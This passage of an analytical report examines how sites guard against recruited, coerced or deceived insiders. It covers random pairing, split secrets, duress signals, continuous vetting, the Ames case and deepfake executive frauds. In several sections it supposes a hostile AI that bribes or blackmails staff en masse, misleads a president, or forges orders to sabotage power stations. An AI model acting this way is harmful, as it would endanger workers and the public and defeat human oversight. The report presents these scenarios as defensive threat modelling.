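People who change jobs every few years can still work beside the same partner for a long time. A site could instead draw a new pair for every shift. Suppose that 40 people are qualified for a post, that it needs one pair per shift, and that a recruiter has compromised two of the 40. There are 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 possible pairs, so the chance that the draw puts those two together is 1 in 780 per shift. The chance that it happens at least once in 250 shifts is:

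1 − (779/780)^250 ≈ 27%

If partners were fixed, the recruiter would pick two people who already worked together, and they could act on their next shift. Under random pairing, he waits an average of 780 shifts for his two recruits to be paired, more than two years at one shift a day. This does not stop him, since the chance that they have been paired reaches 80 percent after 1,250 shifts. If a site drew five separate pairs per shift for equally critical posts, the chance would reach 80 percent within 250 shifts.

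The delay helps most if something else is likely to remove one of the recruits while they wait. If screening, a transfer or a confession does so once in 250 shifts on average, the draw has only a 24 percent chance of pairing them first, however long the recruiter is willing to wait.

Whoever controls a random assignment system can rig it. The customs service at Madagascar's main port was supposed to assign import declarations to inspectors at random, so that the brokers who file them could not choose a friendly one. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) found that inspectors handled 10 percent of declarations in breach of this rule. Some brokers got particular inspectors far more often than chance would allow. Those inspectors cleared the brokers' declarations faster and found fraud in them less often, although the goods carried a higher risk of tax evasion.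 The researchers did not observe any bribes, but concluded that brokers had probably paid computer staff or the port manager to rig the assignments.

The customs service then handed the draw to an outside organisation, which almost eliminated the suspicious pairings. Within months, computer staff got around this by withholding 7.2 percent of declarations from the outside organisation, and the old partnerships reappeared among those declarations. A nuclear site that adopted random pairing would therefore need to treat the person who runs the roster as an insider threat. Auditors could also check for manipulation by comparing the pairs that actually worked together with what chance predicts, as Chalendard and colleagues did.

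### What strangers fail to notice

Random pairing also weakens the reliability program, which depends on colleagues noticing when someone changes. Fraudsters often show signs such as financial trouble or living beyond their means, according to ACFE's *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). A partner of five years may notice that a technician has stopped talking about his debts and bought a new car, but someone who met him that morning can't see the change.

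In the 40-person draw, people would work with any given colleague on only one in 39 of their own shifts. If a site instead divided the staff into five crews of eight that took turns, and drew each pair from the crew on duty, people would work with each crewmate on one in seven of their own shifts. But a recruiter could then target two members of the same crew, and the chance that they would be paired at least once in 250 shifts would be 84 percent, compared with 27 percent in the 40-person draw.

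It may be better for a supervisor, rather than the partner, to watch for changes in a person's behaviour, because a supervisor who stays with the same people for years can get to know them even if their partners change every shift. This relies more on the supervisor, who would need at least as much screening as the people on the roster.

### Observers in another room

Casinos guard against collusion partly by having surveillance staff watch from secluded rooms. These staff must know how to play every table game to recognise cheating. They report through a chain that bypasses the general manager, in case the manager is involved. Because they rarely deal with the people they watch, they are less prone to the "halo effect", the tendency to assume that a likeable colleague is honest. Remote observers mainly address collusion for gain, but they may also spot a habit that everyone on the floor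 has come to accept.

The drug plants keep security and surveillance in one team, and Bunn and Glynn see arguments both for combining and for separating them. A separate surveillance team makes it harder for a security officer and a technician to steal together, but its members may not know individual staff well enough to interpret what they see. Staff who feel constantly suspected are also likely to be less loyal and less willing to report problems, so cameras could reduce the reporting that other defences depend on.

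Observers cannot tell willing partners from coerced ones if both follow the normal procedure. The observers also see only what the cameras and network deliver, so an attacker who can alter the pictures does not need to recruit them.

### Split knowledge, repeated work and delay

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir proposed a way to split a secret into shares so that a chosen number of them, in any combination, recovers it and any smaller number reveals nothing about it. In the simplest version, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each person receives a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two people can combine their points to find the line and therefore the secret, but a single point leaves every height possible. A curve of higher degree requires more points.

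Pedersen describes how ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, uses this method. Recovering one of the internet's central security keys takes at least five people who hold shares of the key, and ICANN deliberately chose its community representatives from around the world. If 5 percent of people accept a recruiter's offer, the recruiter's formula gives a 0.006 percent chance of recruiting five before anyone reports it when 30 percent of people report, and a 19 percent chance when only 2 percent do.

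Splitting a secret raises the number of people who must agree, but it protects against coercion only if the holders are far apart. The Brink's-Mat robbers found both holders in one building. The owner can also be locked out if too many holders die, quit or lose their shares. Having a single holder is risky too. In 2008 the only person with the keys to San Francisco's computer networks refused to hand them over, and the city lost control of the networks for weeks. Split knowledge also cannot prevent an act that needs no secret, such as opening a valve by hand.

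Requiring both people to do the work separately addresses misplaced trust. Pedersen describes ISE-T ("I See Everything Twice"), an experimental system in which two computer administrators each make a change on their own copy. The system accepts the change only if the two versions match. When the researchers asked test users to plant backdoors, no two users chose the same one, so the system caught them all. The system doubles the labour, and two administrators who agree beforehand can still defeat it.

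Enforced delay gives other people time to notice that something is wrong. A time lock keeps a vault shut until a set hour, even for someone with the right combination. A bankers' committee recommended in 1904 that a second person confirm the hour, since whoever sets the lock could otherwise choose one that suited a thief. The thirty-minute timer on a Minuteman launch command serves the same purpose.

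Delay alone does little if nobody can raise the alarm. The Northern Bank robbers held hostages and waited for the bank to close. Delay also doesn't work for urgent tasks, because an operator may have only minutes to shut down a failing pump. It suits acts that are almost never urgent, such as changing codes or opening a vault.

### Duress signals

A duress signal is a covert sign that a person is acting under threat. A Sandia study of 23 major heists, summarised by Camp and Williams in *Preliminary Results from a Comparative Analysis of Counterintelligence and Insider Threat Mitigation*, found that coerced employees were the most common source of inside help. Bunn and Sagan (2018) add in *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage* that conspiracies outnumbered single insiders in the same study. Major heists resemble a planned attack on a guarded site more closely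 than ordinary fraud does, though they are not a fair sample of all crime.

Pedersen describes a procedure for opening a credit union in the morning in which a missing signal raises the alarm. One employee goes in alone and checks the building while a colleague watches from outside, with a phone line open between them. The first employee must then come back out and give an agreed all-clear sign. If the employee does not reappear within a set time, the colleague calls the police, so someone held at gunpoint inside does not have to do anything to get help.

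The procedure fails if the attackers know the sign and can force the employee to give it. It also fails if they hold the employee's family elsewhere, because the employee then has a strong reason to give the all-clear. Pedersen looked for historical safeguards against such extreme coercion and found none. A duress signal is therefore most useful when staff believe that security will respond quietly and try to protect the hostages before doing anything visible at the site. Frequent false alarms are another problem, as they were at Y-12.

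Blackmail by an AI would fit this pattern, because the threat would arrive remotely and the employee could keep working normally. Signalling duress through a phone or computer that the AI might be monitoring would be dangerous, so a word to a colleague or a gesture at a checkpoint would be safer.

### Rewards for reporting, and an AI that approaches everyone

Rewards make it risky to propose a crime, because the person who hears the proposal can profit by exposing it. The evidence for them is mixed. In ACFE's data, the median loss was $100,000 where the employer rewarded whistleblowers and $108,000 where it did not, one of the smallest differences for any control. Frauds ended sooner where rewards were offered, after 8 months rather than 12. Several casino managers told Bunn and Glynn that anonymous tip lines were among their most productive security programs, even though they thought ordinary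 staff would bother to report only obvious misconduct. Rewards may also attract false or malicious accusations, which someone has to investigate fairly.

Reporting matters more if one AI approaches a whole workforce at once. If it contacted all 40 people in the example and 5 percent accepted, it would recruit two on average. But any of the 40 could report it. If each person independently had a 2 percent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be 55 percent. If each had a 10 percent chance, it would be nearly 99 percent. One report can protect the whole site if security staff quickly warn everyone what the approach looks like.

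Without a report, random pairing gets weaker quickly as the number of recruits grows, because each new recruit can be paired with all the earlier ones:

| Compromised staff out of 40 | Chance per shift that both partners are compromised | Chance over 250 shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 780 | 27% |
| 3 | 1 in 260 | 62% |
| 4 | 1 in 130 | 85% |
| 6 | 1 in 52 | 99% |

Fixed pairs can be safer than random pairing against this kind of mass approach. If each of the 40 people independently had a 5 percent chance of accepting and nobody reported the approach, the chance that both members of at least one of 20 fixed pairs would accept is about 5 percent. With random pairing, the chance that two recruits would share a shift within 250 shifts is about 31 percent, because any two recruits could be paired.

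The advantage reverses if recruits can win over their own partners. If recruits persuade 25 percent of the partners whom the AI failed to recruit, the risk with fixed pairs rises to about 41 percent. The two arrangements are about equally risky at a success rate of 17 percent. A site that fears mass recruitment would therefore need to know how likely its staff are to follow a trusted partner into a crime, which nobody has measured at a critical post.

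Pairing people from separate departments would also lose some of its value, because recruits who dealt only with the AI would not need to trust each other. Split knowledge holds up better, because the AI must still recruit a set number of particular people. Delay also holds up better, because it gives more of the people the AI has approached time to come forward.

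## Whether screening and monitoring catch a bribed or coerced worker

Pairing rules, split secrets and delays limit what a recruited employee can do. Screening and monitoring are meant to find that employee before he acts, or to find the people a recruiter would be likely to approach. The PRP has been trying to do this for decades, and the physician Herbert Abrams published figures on how many people it removed.

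### Sixteen years of removals

The figures in the table come from the Pentagon's annual reports for 1975 through 1990, which Abrams (1991) compiled in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*.

| Year | People in the PRP | Decertified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
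| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

The program probably shrank because the military had fewer weapons, kept them at fewer sites and replaced some guards with automated systems. Drug abuse accounted for 30 percent of removals, aberrant behaviour and similar traits for 20 percent, courts-martial and convictions for 16 percent, poor attitude for 15 percent, alcohol for 11 percent and negligence for 8 percent.

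One reading is that screening and monitoring work. They removed about 66,000 people in sixteen years, and Abrams (1986), in *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, attributes the later fall in the removal rate mainly to the drug tests and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981. Surveys cited by Abrams support this explanation. The share of service members aged 18 to 25 who reported recent drug use fell from nearly 40 percent in 1980 to about 14 percent in 1985.

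The other reading is that unreliable people keep passing the entry checks, since everyone removed had passed them. At 3 percent a year, the program would remove about one in nine of the people it certified within four years. Abrams concluded that the nuclear forces contained at least 1,900 unstable people at any one time. That estimate is shaky because it treats the number of people removed over a year as the number present at one time, and it includes people removed for a poor attitude. Both readings could be right, because the figures count only the people officials found.

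Officials missed some drug users or failed to act. In one army missile unit, 23 alleged drug users stayed in the Personnel Reliability Program because nobody had hard evidence against them. Elsewhere, a company commander who knew replacements were scarce for three months ignored a subordinate's request for drug testing. Removing someone leaves a gap in the roster, so commanders have a reason not to investigate closely.

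None of this shows how well the program catches bribery. Bribery was not one of the six official grounds for removal, although officials might have counted a soldier caught taking money under courts-martial. Drug use is also easier to detect than bribery because it shows up in urine tests. The figures end in 1990, so they describe the Cold War force and predate today's automated monitoring.

### Four cases at Bangor

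The Bangor submarine base in Washington State had 1,024 PRP-certified people, who handled about 1,700 nuclear weapons. Between January 1989 and January 1990, four certified people with links to the base killed themselves or others:

- An 18-year-old Marine killed himself while on guard at the weapons facility.
- Tommy Metcalf, a technician on the submarine Alaska who helped carry out orders to fire its missiles, murdered an elderly couple in their home.
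- William Pawlyk, a reserve commander who had served on a nuclear submarine, stabbed two people to death.
- Shyam Drizpaul, a technician on the submarine Michigan in the same kind of job as Metcalf, shot dead two crewmates and a shop clerk, and then killed himself.

According to Abrams, recent reviews had found nothing that might have led to any of them losing their certification. Yet two of the cases had obvious warning signs. The Marine had talked about suicide for weeks and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. Drizpaul drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and said he was a trained assassin, but nobody told his superiors.

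These cases show how much the PRP depends on colleagues reporting concerns. None of the four is known to have tried to misuse a weapon, and none of the cases involved a recruiter. A bribed technician who wanted to keep his job would give colleagues far less to report than Drizpaul did.

### Automated checks

The US government has since added a source of warnings that doesn't depend on colleagues. Trusted Workforce 2.0, a federal vetting reform begun in 2018, makes automated record searches the core of continuous evaluation, which officials now usually call "continuous vetting". The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Continuous Evaluation Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) lists seven kinds of record: clearance status, terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit reports and commercial public records. The searches leave out social media, although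 the U.S. Code allows agencies to use it.

When a search finds something relevant, software alerts security staff, who check that the record belongs to the right person and is serious enough to pursue. Investigators then gather the facts, and officials decide whether the person keeps the clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) may instead help the person fix the problem, according to its web page *Continuous Vetting*. In June 2026 a DCSA official said the agency was trying to use AI for "little tiny decisions" that it then passes to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*).

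DCSA continuously vetted about 4.18 million federal employees and contractors in fiscal 2025, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025). The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials who run the reform, reports that agencies had enrolled 78 percent of the whole vetted workforce in continuous vetting by the end of June 2026. Agencies had already enrolled people in national security posts, and most of the people not yet enrolled are in less sensitive jobs.

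The DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June, with a few exceptions. This presumably ends the reinvestigation every five years that the PRP manual describes for most people in the program. Jones explains in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* that cleared contractors must still update a long questionnaire every five years.

The government therefore retired the old check before it had finished the new one. People in national security posts are under the second of three versions of the new check, and the full version is due in fiscal 2028. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony from Congress's audit office, reports that the full version depends on a computer system the Pentagon originally planned to finish in 2019. The Performance Accountability Council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor", partly because improvements to continuous evaluation were delayed.

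Investigators also have a growing backlog of alerts. Czyz reports that the number needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025. Jones estimated from an official chart that it had fallen to about 50,000 a quarter by early 2026. But alert cases awaiting investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the following quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

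Continuous evaluation finds some problems sooner than periodic reinvestigation does. The DCSA estimates that it identifies them three years earlier in high-risk posts and seven years earlier in moderate-risk ones. Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* describes a case in which an alert about a person with ties to known or suspected terrorists came eight years before the next scheduled reinvestigation. But periodic reinvestigation is very slow, and these comparisons don't show what share of bribed employees either system would find.

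### What money, travel and the polygraph can reveal

Credit reports are better at showing who might accept a bribe than who has taken one. They record debts, which a recruiter can offer to pay off. A technician who uses a bribe to repay his loans will probably have a better credit report than before. Searches for suspicious financial activity are more likely to reveal a bribe because they can find unexplained deposits, but only if the money passes through an institution that reports it. Financial disclosure, in which employees list their income, property and debts, works only if they tell the truth or someone compares the list with other records.

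Travel data can expose a trip that an employee failed to report. According to ClearanceJobs, the Department of Homeland Security set up a service to feed travel records into continuous evaluation. These records are useful against a spy who meets his handler abroad, but a recruiter who works online may never ask anyone to travel.

A polygraph examiner can ask about matters that appear in no record. The machine measures reactions such as pulse, breathing and sweating during the questioning, and the examiner judges whether those reactions suggest deception.

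### Aldrich Ames

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who worked in counterintelligence against Moscow, took Russian money for nine years. He received about $2.5 million, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994). His information led to the execution of at least ten CIA and FBI sources, according to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General.

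Ames showed warning signs before the payments began. *Ames*, a government account of his weaknesses, records that he left Top Secret communications equipment unsecured in 1980 and later failed to report a relationship with a foreign national, Rosario Casas Dupuy, whom he went on to marry.

Aldrich Ames's wealth was easy to see. WETA's *DC's Spy Mailboxes* (2024) describes a $540,000 house bought in 1989, a Jaguar and thousands of dollars in international phone calls. ClearanceJobs' *Lessons from Aldrich Ames* (2022) notes that he paid for the house in cash and that a colleague reported his new wealth. He explained it by saying his wife's family in Colombia was rich. A CIA memo flagged his unexplained wealth in December 1990, as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence records, but the FBI did not arrest him until February 1994.

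Ames also passed two polygraph tests, in 1986 and 1991, the second after the memo. According to a draft report by the CIA's inspector general, cited in Deseret News' *Warnings on Ames Ignored, Report Says*, he passed despite signs that he had lied about key financial questions. The inspector general identified more than a dozen officials who had ignored warnings or overlooked complaints, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Officials Are Criticized in Report on Ames Spy Case* (1994). When investigators finally went through his finances, they found more than $1.3 million they could not explain.

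A description from a Russian informant exposed Ames. In the Los Angeles Times' *Russian Informant Credited With Unmasking CIA Spy*, a CIA official says that without it, Ames might "still be driving his Jaguar into the CIA parking lot." Intelligence services have human officers who may change sides, but if an AI did the recruiting, there might be no one involved who could do so. Investigators would then have to hope to find records of its conversations or payments.

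Today's checks might have flagged Ames's deposits years earlier. But the CIA already had a colleague's report, a memo and two polygraph tests, and another alert would have gone to the same kind of officials. Investigators also dismissed the report about Glenn Souther, the Navy photographer. Two well-known failures are not enough to estimate how often security staff mishandle warnings, partly because a spy caught in his first month gets much less attention.

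### The base-rate problem

The warning that mattered in Ames's case was one of many at the time. His superiors are easy to blame because everyone now knows which one it was. Even a good check for something rare flags mostly innocent people.

Suppose that 10 workers out of 100,000 have taken bribes. A check catches 80 percent of bribed workers and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones. It flags 8 of the 10 bribed workers and about 1,000 of the 99,990 honest ones, so the share of flags that are right is:

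8 / (8 + 1,000) ≈ 0.8%

Investigators would have to clear about 125 honest people for each bribed worker they found, and would miss two bribed workers. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Bribed workers flagged | Honest workers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| The check catches every bribed worker | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
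| The check wrongly flags only 0.1% | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| A second, independent check of everyone flagged | 6.4 | 10 | 39% |
| 1,000 workers have taken bribes | 800 | 990 | 45% |

Catching every bribed worker would hardly raise the odds that a flagged worker has been bribed. Reducing false flags would raise them much more, but for half of all flags to be right, the check could wrongly flag only about 8 in every 100,000 honest people. A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's, but often they won't be. An honest clerk who inherits money may look suspicious to both her bank and her colleagues, and a bribed clerk with a convincing cover story may satisfy both.

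The last row of the table is somewhat reassuring about an AI that recruits on a large scale. The more people it bribes, the more likely each flag is to be correct, and investigators who find one recruit could look for the same pattern in others. They would not have these advantages against an AI that needs only two people at one post.

In practice, alerts are about as common as the false ones in the example. The Performance Accountability Council's report for late 2025 gives an average of 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every hundred people enrolled, or about 4,500 a year per 100,000 people. Most presumably report real debts or arrests that officials want to know about, but someone looking for ten bribed workers would still have to find them among all these alerts.

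Sorting alerts by risk reduces the number that need close review. The Department of Homeland Security, which seems to count alerts more broadly, handled more than 500,000 in one quarter of 2026 and classed 92 percent as low risk and 2 percent as high risk (Jamison, 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*). That still leaves about 10,000 high-risk alerts, and a bribe that looked like an ordinary deposit might be classed as low risk.

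The check is still useful despite its false alarms. If clearing each flag took one working day, finding a bribed worker in the original example would take about 126 days of work, a small effort to protect a nuclear weapon. Extending the same checks to whole infrastructure workforces would be much harder to justify on cost. The greater danger is that investigators get used to innocent explanations, much as the guards at Y-12 got used to false alarms. An investigator who has just heard 125 true explanations, such as inheritances or gifts from relatives, may well believe a bribed worker's false one. If investigators wrongly cleared half of the bribed workers who were flagged, the check would catch only 4 out of 10 bribed workers.

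The 80 percent figure is a guess. Nobody can measure it from real cases, because the bribed workers whom security staff miss are never counted. An agency could estimate it by adding invented employees with suspicious records to the system, then recording how many its staff pursue and how long they take.

### Cases that leave little to find

A bribe may not show up in a worker's financial records if the money never passes through an account in his name. A worker who acts out of conviction or resentment may receive no money at all. A worker who has been tricked into helping an adversary could pass a polygraph because he believes he has never helped one.

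Coercion can be just as hard to find. No search of credit or travel records would have revealed that the Northern Bank robbers were holding two officials' families hostage. A supervisor might notice that a coerced employee looks frightened, and the employee might use a duress signal, but continuous evaluation has almost no evidence to examine unless the threats go on for months.

Monitoring is also more likely to catch a bribed employee the longer he is active. Ames spied for nine years, which gave his colleagues many chances to notice. If monitoring had a 20 percent chance of exposing a bribed employee in any given year, it would have about an 87 percent chance of exposing him over nine years. The chance would be less than 1 percent for an employee who committed sabotage within two weeks of taking the money. The Department of Homeland Security takes an average of 13 days to review an alert,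 so even an alert raised on the first day might not be reviewed in time.

Monitoring is therefore likely to work better against long-term spying than against a single act of sabotage. It can also identify people in debt or distress before a recruiter approaches them, giving officials a chance to help. If that help leaves fewer people willing to accept an offer, the recruiter is less likely to succeed, even if nobody ever detects a bribe.

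### Privacy and fairness

The Department of Defense says its vetting records may include mental health history, income tax returns, drug and alcohol use, and the names of relatives. In 2024 ODNI expanded its continuous evaluation records to cover more people and added personnel surveys as a source.

Officials reply that employees agree to the checks when they sign the clearance forms, and that the searches end when they leave government service. Employees can also opt out, but the agency then can't renew its approval of them, so they could lose their jobs. This may be a fair condition for someone who works on nuclear weapons, who knows what the post involves. It is harder to defend for a clerk in a low-risk job, and the government plans to offer continuous evaluation for those posts too by September 2027.

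The files are also valuable to a recruiter. In 2015, two breaches exposed sensitive information from federal personnel systems, including vetting files on more than 22 million people, according to Czyz. Records that help an agency find employees in debt would help an adversary find them too, and AI could search millions of files for the most promising targets. In February 2026, the Pentagon was still moving the data off its older computer systems, although better systems are the protection usually proposed. Collecting less data and deleting it sooner would protect employees even if the newer systems failed.

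Being wrongly flagged can hurt an honest employee's career. Jamison quotes a contractor's security director who said that unresolved alerts had kept some people from moving to new jobs. ODNI says agencies must verify an alert and may not act on it alone, but that doesn't help someone who loses a job offer while waiting. A deadline for each review and a right to see and correct the record would help. According to Federal News Network, agencies want employees to be able to appeal if insider-threat information costs them a clearance.

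Employees who fear for their clearance may also hide their problems, which would make monitoring less effective. A DCSA official said that the agency prefers to hear about an incident from the employee before the system generates an alert, and that people who come forward will probably get help. *Mental health not costing many troops security clearances, data shows* (Winkie, 2023) reports that few troops lose their clearance over mental health.

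That may not reassure a missile officer, because the PRP can suspend people from nuclear duties even if they keep their clearance. Commanders could be more convincing if they published how many people ask for help, how many of them return to nuclear duties, and how long it takes.

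## Whether forged orders can make two honest people comply

Screening and monitoring are meant to identify people who have taken a bribe, are under threat or have become unstable. A forged order can work without any such person. If a technician and his partner both believe their commander wants a cable reconnected, they will reconnect it together, and neither will know there is anything to report.

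### What a partner's agreement is worth

Two-person control depends on the second person being able to recognise a wrong act. A convincing forged order makes the wrong act look right to both people. Each may then take the other's agreement as a sign that the order is real, although both are relying on the same message.

A confirmation is reassuring only if it would be less likely to come when the order is false. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an order is forged. If the operator would get a given confirmation with probability f for a forged order and g for a genuine one, the chance of forgery after hearing it is:

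0.1f / (0.1f + 0.9g)

The table uses assumed values for f and g.

| Confirmation | If forged (f) | If genuine (g) | Remaining chance of forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second voice that the caller supplies | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| A partner who goes along with the first person | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| A partner who judges the same call separately | 60% | 99% | 6% |
| A call-back to a number the operator already had | 1% | 99% | 0.1% |

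A forger's accomplice will always confirm the forged order, so his confirmation is not evidence that the order is genuine. A partner who judges the order independently helps only a little if the forgery is convincing. Calling back to verify the order helps much more because it involves someone the forger doesn't control.

### A code in place of a voice

Nuclear forces guard against forged orders by making the crew check a code against a sealed authenticator instead of relying on the caller's voice, face or rank. An impostor guessing a random six-digit code would have one chance in a million, however well he imitated a general. Even if officers believed a forged order, they would still lack the launch code.

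But both officers check the same sealed code, so a stolen authenticator could deceive them both. Codes can also fail because their owners value speed more than secrecy. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command feared the codes that unlock the missiles would be unavailable in a crisis, and so kept them all set to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, which doesn't quite contradict Blair, because no Minuteman has been launched in war.

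### Major Hering's question

In late 1973, when Richard Nixon was president, Major Harold Hering was training for Minuteman duty at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. He asked how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". The Air Force took him out of training. He got no answer that satisfied him and asked for different duties, but the Air Force moved to discharge him for failing to show "acceptable qualities of leadership".

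At a board of inquiry, the Air Force argued that a launch officer has no need to know whether an order is lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". The board ruled against him, and he left the service in 1975. General Russell Dougherty later said Hering had always put conditions on his willingness to turn the key. Hering denied this and said he would have obeyed, though with a troubled conscience.

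The Air Force had a reason for its position, because if every crew judged the President's state of mind, an enemy could hope that some would refuse. Someone who could not forge an order might also persuade crews to ignore a real one, and an AI could attempt this with many officers at once.

The code on a launch order would be just as valid if the President were ill or deceived. An AI that misled the President would not need to steal an authenticator or talk to a launch officer, and no second person at the President's level has a veto.

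### Nurses and a voice on the telephone

In the best-known test of obedience to an unverified order, published in 1966 by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues, an unknown "doctor" telephoned nurses on hospital wards and told them to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug. The label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, and hospital rules did not allow orders by telephone. Of 22 nurses, 21 were ready to comply before an observer stopped them. The drug was a harmless placebo.

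Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* reports that about half of the compliant nurses had noticed the overdose but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. The others had not noticed it. A second nurse might have caught an overdose that the first overlooked, but if the first had noticed it and deferred to the doctor, the second would have helped only by being more willing to object. If two such nurses had decided independently, both would have complied about 91 percent of the time.

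People are poor at predicting how they would behave. Simply Psychology reports that when researchers described the situation to another 33 nurses, 31 said they would refuse. If a power company asked its operators whether they would obey a suspicious call, most would probably also say no.

A 1977 study by Rank and Jacobson found far less obedience than Hofling's. A caller ordered an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew, and the nurses could talk to colleagues as they normally would. Only 2 of 18 obeyed, according to Get Revising's *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a set of student notes. The caller used the name of a real doctor the nurses knew, which makes this study closer than Hofling's to a modern impersonation.

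With 18 nurses, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 35 percent, which is still well below Hofling's result. The drug, the caller and the chance to consult all differed from Hofling's study, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. The result is consistent with the Air Force's requirement that the second person understand the work. It also suggests that a colleague can be an effective check if the two people talk before acting and at least one of them knows enough to object.

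Hofling's nurses also said they obeyed because doctors often gave orders by telephone, against the rules, and became angry when nurses refused. Breaking the rule therefore did not distinguish an impostor from a real doctor. The same would be true at a power station where managers regularly skipped the call-back because they were in a hurry.

### Arup's video meeting

In January 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received an email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. It invited him to a video conference about confidential transactions. Fortune (2024) reported that he had doubts at first but set them aside after the call and sent the fraudsters about $25.6 million in 15 transfers. He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office, about a week after the first contact.

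Police told reporters that the victim was the only real person on a call that appeared to include several people, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). A second person is meant to check an instruction, but the fake colleagues made this one look as if others had already accepted it.

The Hong Kong government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a June 2024 reply to a legislator, adds that police believed the meeting was a recording made from public video and audio. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the rest of their instructions by text. The employee never had a real exchange with anyone on the screen, so asking a question might have exposed the fraud.

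### False officials and false lawyers

In mid-June 2025, someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal under the name of Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, and contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of them. The likely aim was to gain access to information or accounts, according to a State Department cable described in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*.

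In December the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* traced similar activity back to 2023. The callers posed as White House and Cabinet officials, among others. They opened with a subject the target knew well and soon moved the conversation to an encrypted app. Some asked for money or a copy of a passport, and others for an introduction to someone the target knew.

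They also asked for authentication codes that would let them copy the target's contact list. A code protects against a persuasive caller only if staff never read it out to someone who hasn't yet proved their identity. In a launch centre, the sender has to supply the code, not the crew.

In February 2026 fraudsters targeted Fideuram, the private bank of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), which relies on two unnamed sources, describes a WhatsApp message to Fideuram's chairman that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive. A caller using a clone of a senior lawyer's voice then confirmed the message. The chairman believed both and told his finance department to send the money. The bank lost €95 million and later recovered about €53 million.

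The order that reached the finance department was genuine. If anyone there had called the chairman back, he would have confirmed it, and a code would have passed the check too. This is the weakness Hering identified, except that the chairman was deceived rather than mad. To uncover the deception, someone would have had to check with the chief executive, who had supposedly made the request.

US prosecutors described the same arrangement in an indictment unsealed in November 2026. Three people allegedly used AI to imitate chief executives' voices, and sometimes their images, and told employees to contact a lawyer at a large firm, whom the group also impersonated. One defendant had a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", according to Associated Press' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). These are allegations, and the US Department of Justice's *Three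 Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) lists all three extraditions as pending.

The indictment also allows a rough estimate of how often such calls fail. Prosecutors say the group targeted thousands of companies and took about $129 million between July 2024 and February 2026. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) lists six victims' losses, which average about $5.3 million. If those losses are typical, the group had about 24 victims. Assuming it had 2,000 targets, it succeeded with roughly 1 percent of them.

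That success rate is low, but it was enough to make the crime profitable. An AI trying to stop one particular power station would have only a 1 percent chance, but if any station would serve its purpose, it could try hundreds.

All these callers wanted money, information or access to accounts, and none asked a plant operator to do anything physical. Payments are also easier to reverse than physical actions. Fideuram got back more than half of its money, but nobody can recall an order to open a breaker once the power is out.

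### Listening for a fake

Staff can't count on telling a cloned voice from a real one by ear. In a May 2025 warning, the FBI advised people to listen closely to a caller's tone and choice of words, but added that real and cloned voices "can sound nearly identical". It also told them to look for visual faults such as distorted hands and unnatural movements. Those signs will probably become less useful as the technology improves.

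Even operators who are good at detecting fake calls by ear can be fooled by repeated attempts. If operators caught nine fake calls out of ten, a forger who called 20 sites would have an 88 percent chance of fooling at least one, assuming that each site judged the call separately and did not warn the others.

Hong Kong police suggest asking a caller to turn his head. This would have exposed a recording like the one in the Arup case, but it may not expose a live imitation. They also suggest testing the caller with questions, which depends less on picture quality. ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones* mentions a Ferrari executive who stopped an impostor in 2024 by asking about a book that the real person had recommended. The question worked as an improvised authenticator because the impostor did not know the answer, but it might not work against an AI that had read the two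 men's messages.

### What repeating an order back proves

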